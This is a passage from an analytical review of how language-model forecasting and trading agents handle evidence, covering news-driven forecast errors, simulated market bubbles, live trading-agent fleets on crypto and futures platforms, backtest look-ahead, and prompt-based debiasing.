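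Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but some cannot be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news and got a Brier score of 0.40. If a forecaster's probabilities always favor the answers it gives, its score cannot be worse than 0.34 at that accuracy (0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1). The prompt asked for a "confidence" between 0 and 1. An answer of "no" with a confidence of 0.85 probably means that the event is unlikely, but the scoring formula treats 0.85 as the probability that it happens.

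They describe three ways in which news turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

One is recency bias. Asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6050 on June 13, a model without news predicted no, with a figure of 0.34. Given news that the index was "flirting with 6000" and at record highs, it switched to yes at 0.54. If both figures are probabilities of a yes, the model treated a few days of headlines as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. This example is weaker than the other two because the index being close to the threshold is real evidence, and a single outcome cannot show that 0.54 was too high.

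Models can also give too much weight to rumors. One model was initially 85% confident that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines from late April and May that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%, it predicted with 65% confidence that they would exceed that level. The headlines were about what might happen, but the question was whether tariffs would actually exceed 150% by the deadline.

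The last is a shift in definition. The question "Will MATS applications open in March?" was about an academic program. Without news, the model used that meaning and correctly answered yes. The search returned mostly articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which shares the acronym, and the model answered a question about truck exhibitors instead. Those articles had a likelihood ratio of 1 for the real question, but they changed the model's interpretation because the trucking show is the more prominent meaning of the name.

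Stronger models with their own search tools also forecast some kinds of question worse when they search. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets, 73% of which resolved as "no", at five points in each market's life. Web search improved every model's overall score but made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point. In politics, seven of the ten models did worse with search. GPT-5.2 matched the market's Brier score on political questions without search, but its score was 48% worse than the market's with search. Each category has only 30 markets, and the study gives no confidence intervals.

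The same study found that models did best against the market when the price was near 50% and worst when it was close to 0 or 100%. When Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed with a near-certain market by more than 20 points, it won 20% of the time, compared with 81% when the market was close to even. An agent swayed by exciting coverage of unlikely events would produce this pattern, but so would one that lacks information the traders have. Market prices also have errors at the extremes, such as the favorite-longshot bias, but these are far smaller than 20 points.

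### Current agents gain from the news

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026). Wang and colleagues posed 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, and let eight models research each one using an archive of about 20 million news pages, filtered web search, or both. The agents could not see prediction-market sites. The paper reports rescaled Brier scores, and the table shows them converted back to ordinary Brier scores.

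| Model | Brier score without tools | Brier score with both sources | Pages read per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.180 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.192 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.205 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.6 |

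Every model improved, and those that read more pages tended to improve more, whereas Lu and Zhang's forecasts got worse with news. The archive alone produced about four fifths of the gain and holds nothing from after July 1, so leaked outcomes cannot explain much of the improvement. On the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, all eight models trailed the market price without tools. With both sources, six of them beat the market price or came within about two points of it on the rescaled score.

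Technology and culture gained the most from having both sources, although Karkar and Chopra's models lost the most in similar categories. The agents may have done better because they could search the web for company, regulator and film-industry pages, whereas the earlier models were given ten preselected snippets. So a question's subject does not determine whether news will help. Geopolitics is an exception in both studies. In the newer study, geopolitics lost slightly on average, which Wang and colleagues attribute to coverage that is largely commentary and competing predictions.

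Retrieved news can also improve on a forecast made from a base rate. The Bank of Korea had held its interest rate for a long time, and without tools the models gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.83 that it would hold again in July. Their searches found a split committee vote, the governor's guidance and rising inflation. Every model then lowered its probability of a hold to 0.30 or less, and the bank raised the rate.

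### Tournaments between people and AI

Metaculus, where people and bots forecast the same questions, regularly compares its professional forecasters with the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the near-parity applies only to the best bots.

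The Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and AI, showed the same trend. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 cup and an AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) noted that by August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. The news agency AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. He now argues that their main advantage is speed, which lets them base almost every part of a forecast on explicit base rates where a person would have to rely on judgment.

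An agent that raised nearly every forecast by 16 points, as the small Qwen model did, could not stay level with professionals. But an agent that forecasts well may not weigh news well, because it may be copying someone who does. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this point, among other objections, in reply to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, and Good Judgment sells their forecasts. *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores in the benchmark date from July 2024, and that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. An agent that followed the market would have been misled when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023. According to *Not So Fast*, futures markets swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve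 would stop raising rates, while the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right.

The agents in Wang and colleagues' study came close to market prices without access to the sites that publish them, so copying does not explain their results.

### Whether the bias belongs to weak models

The upward bias in Lu and Zhang's results seems to be mostly a weakness of small, old models. Of the four models given Karkar and Chopra's news snippets, only GPT-5 improved. Qwen3.6-35B, the weakest model in Wang and colleagues' study, gained the least from the same search tools as the other models. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that most of Claude Opus 5's wins in its tests were correct "no" answers on questions with a deadline. A model that believed every story would do badly on such questions. But none of these studies ran a current model through Lu and Zhang's fixed pipeline,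 so some of the difference may come from letting the agent choose what to read.

Strong agents still make narrower mistakes with news. In Wang and colleagues' study, research corrected the average forecast on 41 questions and made it worse than a coin toss on 11. They traced the forecasts on whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight by September 15, which it did not. With the news archive alone, every model gave a probability of at most 0.40. With web search alone, four models rose to between 0.50 and 0.75. With both sources, only the two Qwen models stayed above 0.30. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 relied on a specific launch window relayed on social media, although the head of the program had since said that the launch would come at the end of 2026 or later. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models give more weight to how specific a signal is than to who issued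 it and when, so that salience outweighs credibility.

The case is not typical, since 7 of the 11 questions were about finance, but a broader result also suggests that agents are poor at telling good sources from bad. Each model forecast every question from the archive alone, from the web alone and from both. If an agent with both sources could recognize the better one, its forecast should often beat the other two. The forecast from both sources was the best of the three in 32% of cases, in between in 36% and the worst in 32%, about what a third independent attempt would produce.

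Other errors have little to do with vividness. Nearly all published forecasts put the opening weekend of Disney's live-action *Moana* well above $56.6 million, and the models gave a probability of 0.72 to 0.99 that it would exceed that figure. The film took $43.1 million. Relying on the industry consensus was reasonable, but a probability of 0.99 was too high. When asked whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness, the models applied accurate, official evidence about one gold coin's long production schedule to all Trump coins and missed a $1 coin that the Mint had rushed out.

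Agents built on strong models also seem to underuse base rates. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) includes guidance for agents to establish the base rate before the details, which "keeps a vivid but unrepresentative story from dominating". Cao and colleagues required agents to calculate a starting probability from a quantitative model before adjusting its odds for news that the model left out. On Kalshi questions from April and May 2026, this improved GPT-5.4's Brier score from 0.103 to 0.087 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.170 to 0.128, compared with the usual search loop. Removing the news adjustments worsened the scores for every model on every benchmark.

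## Trading agents in simulated and live markets

Trading differs from forecasting because an order can move the price it was based on. When language model agents trade with each other, each agent's orders become part of the evidence the others see. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) simulates such markets using a share whose correct price anyone can calculate. In real markets nobody knows the correct price, so a trader who seems to overpay may know more than the observer.

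Each of their main markets had 20 agents running on the same model. An agent started with 100 units of cash and 4 shares and traded for 20 periods after three practice rounds. Cash earned 5% interest per period. A share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and after the last period the researchers bought back every share for 14. The share's fundamental value is the amount of cash that would earn the same income:

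$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{average dividend}}{\text{interest rate}} = \frac{0.7}{0.05} = 14$$

The buyback keeps this value constant to the end. Someone who pays 24 for a share earns about 2.9% per period in dividends, compared with 5% on cash, and then loses 10 at the buyback.

The agents did not have to do the division, because their instructions stated that the share was worth exactly 14 at all times. Every round, they also saw the last three prices and trading volumes. The dividend calculation settles what a share will pay its owner, and recent prices add no information about that, so their likelihood ratio is 1. But the prices are more salient, because they change every round while the stated value stays the same. The better evidence cost money in the venture example but was free here, so an agent that neglects it cannot be doing so to save on search costs.

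Averaged over all markets, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, as it often does in experiments with people. Results varied widely between the fourteen models from 2024 and 2025 that Ouyang and Sui tested. The typical gap between the price and 14 (the square root of the mean squared gap they report) was below 0.6 for six models but above 10 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. It was 0.2 for Llama 3.3 70B, a later release of the same size. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic market experiments with agents and also found large differences between model families. The agents' markets approached the equilibrium price more slowly than markets of people, or never reached it.

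### Recent prices and purchase prices

To measure extrapolation, the habit of projecting recent price changes into the future, Ouyang and Sui had every agent forecast the price in the current period and 2, 5 and 10 periods ahead. An agent earned 5 units of cash for each forecast within 2.5 of the actual price. They then regressed the return implied by each forecast on the four most recent returns. The table shows the coefficients after controlling for agent, round and simulation.

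| Past return | Forecast for current period | 2 periods ahead | 5 periods ahead | 10 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.121 | 0.347 | 0.468 | 0.438 |
| One period earlier | 0.212 | 0.413 | 0.488 | 0.380 |
| Two periods earlier | 0.182 | 0.297 | 0.313 | 0.120 |
| Three periods earlier | 0.103 | 0.159 | 0.128 | −0.081 |

When the latest price change was 10 percentage points higher, the agents expected a return about 4.4 points higher over the next ten periods. An agent that expected the price to return to 14 would instead forecast a lower return, because a higher price has further to fall. Ouyang and Sui describe the forecasts as weighted towards recent returns. That fits the ten-period forecasts, but in the other three sets of forecasts the latest return counted for less than the one before it.

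The forecasts affected trading. An agent that expected a 10% higher return in the current period was about 5 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer in that period. In Zheng's investment task, agents made poor choices despite good beliefs, but in this experiment the beliefs appear to be a source of bad trades.

Yet extrapolating was not necessarily a mistake. The agents earned rewards for predicting the price, and if nineteen other agents chase a rising price, it will probably keep rising for a while. Another model rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly the agents' written plans expressed an expectation of reselling to a later buyer at a higher price, and the ratings were about 0.2 higher when the price was above 14. Some agents apparently knew that the share was overpriced and bought it anyway. That can work for one agent but not for all, since someone has to hold the shares when the price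 falls. The published regressions also pool all the models, and a market that stays at 14 has no returns to extrapolate, so the coefficients must come mainly from the models that produced bubbles. Even for those models, prompts that encouraged or discouraged extrapolation changed the size of the bubbles.

Ouyang and Sui also looked for the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. The price an agent paid is an irrelevant cue because it changes neither future dividends nor the buyback. Agents whose shares were worth more than their average purchase price were about 4 percentage points more likely to be net sellers. The difference was still 3 points after controlling for the agents' price forecasts.

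This test has a flaw. The researchers set the purchase price of the original four shares at 14, so an agent that still held only those shares had a "gain" exactly when the share was overpriced and selling was the right decision. The regression does not control for how far the price was above 14, so some of the 4 points may reflect good trading.

Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, ran a test in which the shares had no known value. A model held 30,000 in cash and ten shares bought at 300, and had to buy or sell. GPT-4o sold in 97 of 100 trials when the price had risen to a new high, and bought in 90 of 100 when it had fallen to a new low. The prompt's request for a balanced portfolio cannot explain the sales, because the shares never made up more than about a seventh of the model's wealth. In another condition,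 the price was equally likely to be any given amount above 300 but had come down from an earlier peak, and GPT-4o sold in 85 trials. The peak seems to have served as another reference point. But Hashimoto and colleagues did not ask for forecasts, and a model that expected prices to return to their old level would make the same trades.

### Two fleets of live agents

The largest records of agents trading in real markets come from DX Research Group, a company that builds and runs trading platforms for agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of agents. All seven authors work for the company, so they have the full logs but also an interest in finding that the platform matters more than the model. In their favor, they report that neither fleet had any skill at predicting prices, and they list three earlier results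 they have retracted.

The token fleet's 3,505 agents traded for 21 days in February and March 2026, each managing cryptocurrency that a user had deposited. All ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B. They bought and sold 12 memecoins, which are tokens with no underlying business, and paid 2.3% in fees on every trade.

The futures fleet began in June 2026, and the published record runs to mid-August. Users created more than 500 agents, with about 100 active at a time. The agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of an asset and never expire, on about 100 assets. Most accounts held $10,000 of paper money and traded at live prices. The simulation filled every paper order at the current price and left out the periodic payments that holders of these contracts make to each other, so the results are probably better than real trading would have produced.

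### The edge of a short list

Agents in the futures fleet saw a list of nine contracts: the three that had gained most, the three that had lost most and the three with the highest trading volume. Of the positions they opened, 46.5% were in contracts on this list, compared with the 8.9% expected if they had picked at random from all available contracts.

That gap could exist even if the list did not influence the agents, because contracts are listed when something striking happens to their price or volume, and agents might look for such contracts anyway. Regression discontinuity can separate these explanations by using a cutoff where one thing changes abruptly while everything else changes gradually.

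The researchers ranked contracts by how much they had gained, displayed only the top three, and counted how often agents opened positions at each rank. These counts might fall gradually as the gains get smaller, but nothing in the market itself should cause a large difference between third and fourth place. Fitting a separate trend to each side of the cutoff therefore gives two predictions for the same point, one for a displayed contract and one for a hidden contract. Any jump between them is the effect of being displayed, provided that nothing else changes at that rank.

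The agents chose the last contract shown (rank 3) an estimated 1.75 times as often as the first one hidden (rank 4), with an interval of 1.49 to 2.06. In the raw counts, rank 3 received 290 entries and rank 4 received 160. Only three ranks were displayed, so the trend among them is uncertain, but a drop of almost half between neighbouring ranks is hard to explain by the size of the gains.

Agents chose the listed contracts 5.2 times as often as chance would predict, and being displayed accounts for only part of this preference. If display made agents choose all nine 1.75 times as often, a factor of about 3 would remain unexplained. One likely reason is that the agents chased rising prices. They opened positions in contracts that had gained more than 0.75% in the past hour 2.46 times as often as the availability of such contracts would predict.

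The same method has given similar results for people, who tend to buy shares that catch their attention, as Barber and Odean found. Kaniel and Parham studied lists of the ten best-performing mutual funds in each category, which the *Wall Street Journal* printed every quarter. The tenth fund on a list received 31% more new money than the eleventh, which the newspaper left out, although anyone could have calculated the rankings in advance. There was no jump when the newspaper printed similar lists less prominently in its back pages.

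The trading app Robinhood offers a closer parallel. Its "Top Mover" list showed the 20 shares with the largest price changes among companies worth at least $300 million. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021) found that users were more likely to buy shares just above that threshold than shares just below it with similar price moves. The shares that users rushed into most heavily each day returned about 4.7% less over the following month than their risk would predict. Unlike agents, Robinhood users could also have been drawn to these shares by social media, but that would not produce a jump in buying at $300 million.

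### Is buying from the list a mistake?

The agents may have been sensible to save effort, since examining 100 contracts takes many tool calls and a short list narrows the field with fewer. Investors who follow famous fund managers can be defended on the same grounds, as rationally inattentive. This defense depends on whether the listed contracts were as good as the others.

The contracts the agents chose were probably only slightly worse than the alternatives. Before an agent opened a position while chasing a rise, the price had typically risen 1.37% over four hours. Over the next four hours it fell 0.07%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Agents' choices among the rising contracts did 0.08% worse over the next hour than random choices among them. The recent rise was salient but predicted almost nothing, so an agent that treats it as a reason to buy is overweighting it. But if no other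 available evidence predicts prices either, the contracts have equal prospects, and a bad choice among them loses little beyond fees. So although the list effect is strong evidence about what attracts the agents, it is only weak evidence that they lost money as a result.

The jump at the edge of the list comes from both the platform's display and the model's habit of choosing from the contracts it is shown. The platform's designers influenced the agents' attention by deciding to show three gainers instead of five, but the hidden contracts could still be traded, and a model that looked beyond the list would have shown a smaller jump. The users' strategies do not explain the pattern, since agents favored listed contracts whatever their strategy or prompt template.

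In tests before the token fleet launched, described in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) moved one sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The share of reasoning records that mentioned the fee rose from 3% to 74%. The model and the wording stayed the same, and the sentence had the same value as evidence in both places.

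In another test, agents had to weigh a striking price chart against a less visible compensation rule. The platform periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders. When it eliminated a token called DOGPANTS, the price crashed and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding could have been the better choice. The prompt had described the crash prominently, and the agents took it as proof that their investment had failed. The compensation rule was more diagnostic because it determined what holders would receive.

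### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

Leverage is the size of a position divided by the money that backs it. With leverage of 5, a price move of about 20% against the trader uses up that money, and the exchange then closes the position (liquidation). A trader who wants to keep risk constant should use less leverage when prices swing more.

Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions from the futures fleet into six equal bands by volatility, measured as the standard deviation of hourly price changes over the previous day.

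| Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median return on position | Positions liquidated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5.0 | −0.11% | 0.7% |
| 0.49% | 5.0 | −0.34% | 2.2% |
| 0.70% | 5.0 | −0.45% | 4.6% |
| 0.94% | 5.0 | −0.49% | 3.9% |
| 1.22% | 5.0 | −0.55% | 3.6% |
| 1.75% | 5.0 | −0.98% | 4.3% |

Volatility was almost six times as high in the most volatile band as in the calmest, but median leverage was the same. If hourly changes are independent, the standard deviation of daily price changes is about 1.5% in the calmest band and 8.6% in the most volatile. At leverage of 5, an adverse move of 13 daily standard deviations would wipe out a position's collateral in the calmest band, compared with only 2.3 in the most volatile. The agents put somewhat more money into volatile contracts. Median losses grew with volatility, even when the researchers excluded liquidated positions.

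Volatility is weak evidence of whether a price will rise or fall, but good evidence of how much a position could lose. It can be calculated from past prices alone and was no harder to obtain than the signals the agents followed. This makes it the clearest case in the live data of agents neglecting a diagnostic signal.

However, users rather than the model chose much of the leverage. They set a risk tolerance from 1 to 5, and each step raised the agent's leverage by 0.425 on average. When users named a leverage in their written strategy, agents mostly followed it. Differences between agents, regardless of the market, explained 60% of the variation in leverage. If an agent uses leverage of 5 because its user told it to, the user may be the one who overlooked volatility. People may also choose more aggressive settings when an agent cannot lose real money.

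The liquidations support this reading. Of the 205 liquidated positions, 128 belonged to agents that followed price trends and had the highest trading frequency setting. These agents accounted for only about 11% of all positions. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. Requiring agents to state how close they were to liquidation did not make them choose smaller positions, which suggests that they were not simply unaware of the risk.

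### Nearly half the fleet buys one token

Of the 3,454 active agents in the token fleet, 1,544 bought a token called FEET within one hour on March 1. Purchases peaked at 441 in a minute. The agents could not send each other messages, but they all saw the same market data, and each purchase raised the price and trading volume that the next agents saw.

Buying by others can be useful evidence when the buyers know different things. These agents ran on one model and read one market feed, so the thousandth purchase added almost no information to the first. An agent that treated rising volume as stronger evidence was counting the same information many times. Barton and colleagues do not claim to have isolated this mechanism, but they list the shared prompt, model and data as likely contributors, along with the usual effect of attention on speculative markets.

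Their other evidence of herding is weaker. They count 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. But the fleet made about 300,000 trades in 21 days, or roughly eight per token every ten minutes, so ten sales in that time is not unusual. Their evidence that the agents also disagreed is similarly weak. They report that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods with both buyers and sellers of the same token, but a period qualified even if only one trade was on the other side.

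The median account in the token fleet ended with about 49% of the money put into it, and only 16.2% of accounts made a profit. High fees and the planned elimination of tokens would have made this a hard market for any trader.

### Agents against retail traders

Barton and colleagues compared the futures fleet with 1,961 people who traded on the same exchange, Hyperliquid, and had accounts of similar size. The figures cover short periods ending on August 15.

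| | Agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money (4 days) | 41% | 50% |
| Median time a position was held (4 days) | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Accounts in profit (1 week) | 15% | 53% |
| New positions betting on a rise | about 78% | about 60% |

The agents also had several times the leverage of the retail traders, measured against the whole account. Over the longer period to late July, the futures fleet lost $217,000 at a common fee rate and would have lost $148,000 without fees.

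The 9-point gap in winning trades is only about 1.4 standard errors after correcting for the similarity of trades made on the same day. The agents completed only 353 trades in those four days, and Barton and colleagues warn that this similarity makes ordinary error margins about 2.5 times too narrow. The difference in profitable accounts is much larger, but one falling week could produce it, because the agents bet on rising prices more often. The people in the comparison also came from the exchange's leaderboard, so they may trade better than average. Even so, the agents' losses over the longer period leave little reason to think they traded well.

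### Replaying the same decisions with other models

The token fleet ran entirely on a Qwen model, and 86 of the 91 active agents in the futures fleet used Qwen3.7-Plus on July 22. The company replayed 416 situations from its logs to see whether a different model would trade better. It measured regret, the gap between the return on the model's choice and the best return available.

Three models had average regrets between 2.633% and 2.644%, with no significant differences. The test cost $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 and $8.25 with Qwen3.7-Plus. The models differed more in consistency. When the researchers repeated a situation and required a trade, Claude changed its choice of contract or direction in 35% of situations, compared with 90% to 95% for the two Qwen3.7 models. Their choices were about as good as random ones.

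The three models come from only two families, so this is a narrow test of frontier models. The result also cannot show that they weigh evidence equally well, because if nothing in the prompt predicts the next price move, a perfect reasoner and a careless one will have the same regret on average. The published replay compares the quality and consistency of choices but not how often each model chose displayed contracts, so the effect at the edge of the list may be specific to Qwen.

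### Backtests that hide the future

Live trading cannot be repeated, so many researchers test agents on past prices. These backtests can leak information from the future, a problem called look-ahead. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, because it could trade at the day's closing price on news that came out that evening. It lost 0.067% per trade when the backtest used each headline's actual publication time and traded at the next opening.

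Wang's benchmark shows agents headlines only after publication and covers 56 large US companies in three periods: the rise of 2026, the decline of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Six models from four vendors traded in 91 runs, making decisions after every fifth trading day. Some runs hid company names and dates because models may remember what happened. Wang separated each run's return into the part that came from owning the market or particular types of share and the part that came from choosing well, called alpha. No run had a significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The agents' trades did about as well as the same trades made with random shares from the same industry. On KTD-Fin, a benchmark of Chinese shares that hides identities and dates, most of the agents' returns also came from market exposure and investment style.

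The benchmark scores each share's recent news by its tone. For all five models that traded regularly, an increase of one standard deviation in this score raised the chance of buying the share by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3%. But the correlation between the score and the share's return over the next five days, relative to the market, was only 0.004, so the agents overweighted good news.

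As with the displayed contracts, the mistake cost little. When Wang removed the headlines from two models' prompts, their returns fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points, well within chance. Giving them headlines about the wrong companies also had no clear effect. The large companies in the test attract so much attention that their prices probably reflected the news before the agents could trade. News might be useful for trading small companies, whose prices react more slowly.

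The agents tended to sell the shares that were furthest below their highest price of the past year. This does not match the disposition effect, which would lead them to hold on to shares that had lost money. It does not directly contradict it either, because a share can be far below its yearly high and still above the agent's purchase price. The shares they sold beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days.

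These agents also responded to market risk, unlike the futures fleet. In the 2020 crash they cut their stock holdings from 69% of their money at the market's peak to 14% at its lowest point, then missed much of the recovery because they were only 42% in stocks by the end of June. Wang's prompt included a label for the state of the market, from "risk-on" to "risk-off", and a standard index of expected volatility, whereas agents in the futures fleet had a user's risk setting to follow. Models may act on risk when the prompt describes it and no user has already set the level, but the two studies also used different models, markets and account rules.

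## What prompts, reasoning and tools change

Wang's trading agents sold most of their shares in the 2020 crash, perhaps because their prompt labelled the state of the market. The futures-trading agents that Barton and colleagues studied used the same leverage in calm and volatile markets. If a label in the prompt can explain that difference, developers may be able to correct how an agent uses evidence without retraining the model. Researchers have tried rewording prompts, turning on reasoning modes, adding tools and fixed decision rules, and altering a model's internal activations.

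The results vary widely, and much of the variation seems to depend on what the model lacked. Space to calculate helps when a model has the right probabilities but no room to combine them. Longer reasoning may not help a model that lacks information about how well a symptom or headline predicts the outcome, because that information may have to come from another source.

### Instructions to be rational

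The simplest remedy is an instruction. Bini and colleagues asked twelve models 16 classic bias questions and tested a short instruction to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility theory. With it, the models gave more rational answers and fewer human-like ones on both belief and preference questions, but the gain was modest. The instruction also changed how confident the models reported being and whether they described their reasoning as intuitive or analytical. Versions that added useful information to the same instruction did not reduce the biases.

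Even the modest gain may overstate how much the instruction helped on preference questions. The researchers scored those answers as rational if they followed expected utility theory, so the instruction named the scoring standard. It revealed less on belief questions, where the model still had to get the probability right.

General debiasing instructions, such as telling a model to think carefully and use only objective facts, can also lower accuracy. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B with and without such instructions, on questions that either included or left out a trigger such as an irrelevant anchor. The instructions lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on judgment questions, which include anchoring and base-rate neglect. They changed accuracy by about 1 point on questions that tested for a preference for the first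 item in a comparison, a form of salience by position. That test had only 100 items, so the change could be chance.

The same approach worked well on survey questions, where the models tended to pick the first option. The score for ignoring an option's position rose by 40.5 points. Perhaps the advice helps when it is clear exactly what to ignore. "Be objective" does not specify how far a base rate should move an answer. The judgment result also needs careful interpretation, because Huang and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it matched the model's answer without the trigger. An instruction that moved both answers towards the truth by different amounts would look harmful on that measure.

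### Prompts that shrink or inflate a bubble

Ouyang and Sui used much more specific prompts in their simulated markets, where agents traded a share worth 14. They listed twenty habits that theories of bubbles describe and wrote two prompts for each, one encouraging it and one discouraging it. Every agent in a market received the same prompt. With no extra prompt, the average price was 16.96.

| Habit that the prompt targets | Average price when encouraged | Average price when discouraged |
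|---|---|---|
| Believing that a new era has begun | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Chasing price trends | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Relying on what comes easily to mind | 16.96 | 16.70 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

(Ouyang and Sui's discussion treats some of these figures as scores for the habits themselves. Those scores run from 0 to 1, so the figures must be prices.)

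The prompt against extrapolation cut the share's overpricing by about three quarters, from 2.96 to 0.73. All twenty discouraging prompts lowered the average price, but only eight did so by more than two standard errors.

The bubbles formed even though the agents' basic instructions already told them to be rational and maximize profit, the kind of instruction that helped a little in Bini and colleagues' test. The successful prompts were more concrete. The one against trend-chasing told agents to give less weight to recent prices and to put the share's constant value first. The agents already had that value, so the prompt mostly made the better evidence more prominent. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, restating the sources' track records likewise gave those records an influence they had lacked.

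The last two rows weaken the case for using prompts as a cure. The prompts about availability bias, the habit closest to overweighting vivid evidence, hardly changed the price in either direction. The price closest to 14 came from a prompt that encouraged loss aversion, which made the agents cautious enough to offset their optimism. A market can therefore reach the right price because its agents have two opposite biases that offset each other. An agent that is loss-averse in every market would presumably also pass up good investments.

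Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require debiasing instructions in commercial trading agents. That would be easiest where a regulator knows which bias causes the problem and what the asset is worth. Both were known in their markets, but this is rarely true outside a laboratory. Their experiment also corrected every agent at once, so it does not show whether a single corrected agent would still resist the bias while uncorrected agents bid the price up.

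### Prompts about base rates

In Lu and Zhang's tests, the small Qwen model made worse forecasts after reading news, with a Brier score of 0.250 instead of 0.159. They then wrote a prompt that stressed base rates and told the model to discount speculative coverage. They also raised the minimum relevance rating for articles from 4 to 5 out of 6 and cut the maximum number of articles from ten to five. The score improved to 0.184.

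Nearly all of the gain came from a lower average forecast, which fell from 0.49 to 0.39 when 15% of the events happened. The prompt hardly improved the model's ability to tell which events would happen. When the score is split as before, a smaller squared gap between the average forecast and the true share accounts for 0.058 of the 0.066 improvement. The remaining error was 0.126, so even a perfect correction to the average would only have matched the 0.127 that comes from forecasting 15% for every event.

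Lu and Zhang changed the prompt and the selection of articles at the same time. The model's average forecast had risen with the number of articles it read, so giving it fewer articles may account for much of the effect.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compares more than 30 forecasting prompts with a control. A prompt that asked for the base rate first improved the Brier score by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. A prompt that asked for Bayesian reasoning made the score significantly worse, by 0.03. The only other prompt that differed significantly from the control had the model propose, evaluate and select forecasts, and it also made the score worse.

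One possible reason that asking for Bayes' rule hurts forecasts is that the rule needs likelihood ratios, which a forecasting question does not supply, so the model has to invent them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that a model asked for these ratios directly gave inflated values. With inflated ratios, the answer is wrong even if the model applies the rule correctly.

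### One forecast for each article

Lu and Zhang's other remedy changed the procedure rather than the wording. The model made one forecast from each article and one without any article, and the system took the median. This improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222.

A hypothetical example shows why forecasting from each article separately and taking the median helps. Suppose a model starts at 0.33 and treats every article on the topic as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. If it reads ten articles together, it multiplies the odds by 1.1 ten times, or by about 2.6 in total, and arrives at 0.56. If it reads them separately, each forecast is about 0.35, and so is the median. When the ten articles repeat one press release, reading them together counts the same fact ten times, and 0.35 is the correct forecast.

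When the articles report ten independent facts, 0.56 is correct and the median discards nine of those facts. The procedure is therefore better suited to news, which often repeats the same facts, than to blood tests. It also doesn't help if the model misreads individual articles, which may be why the score stayed well above the model's 0.159 with no news.

### Asking traders to state their risk

To make agents in the futures fleet notice a neglected signal, Barton and colleagues required them to calculate and state how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position. They considered this the strongest prompt change they tried, but it failed. Agents stated the distance in only 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and they chose the same position sizes whether they stated it or not.

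The agents that stated the distance later lost positions to liquidation more often, in 5.8% of cases against 1.2%. The calculation did not necessarily cause the liquidations. Barton and colleagues think the agents planning aggressive trades were the ones that wrote the distance down.

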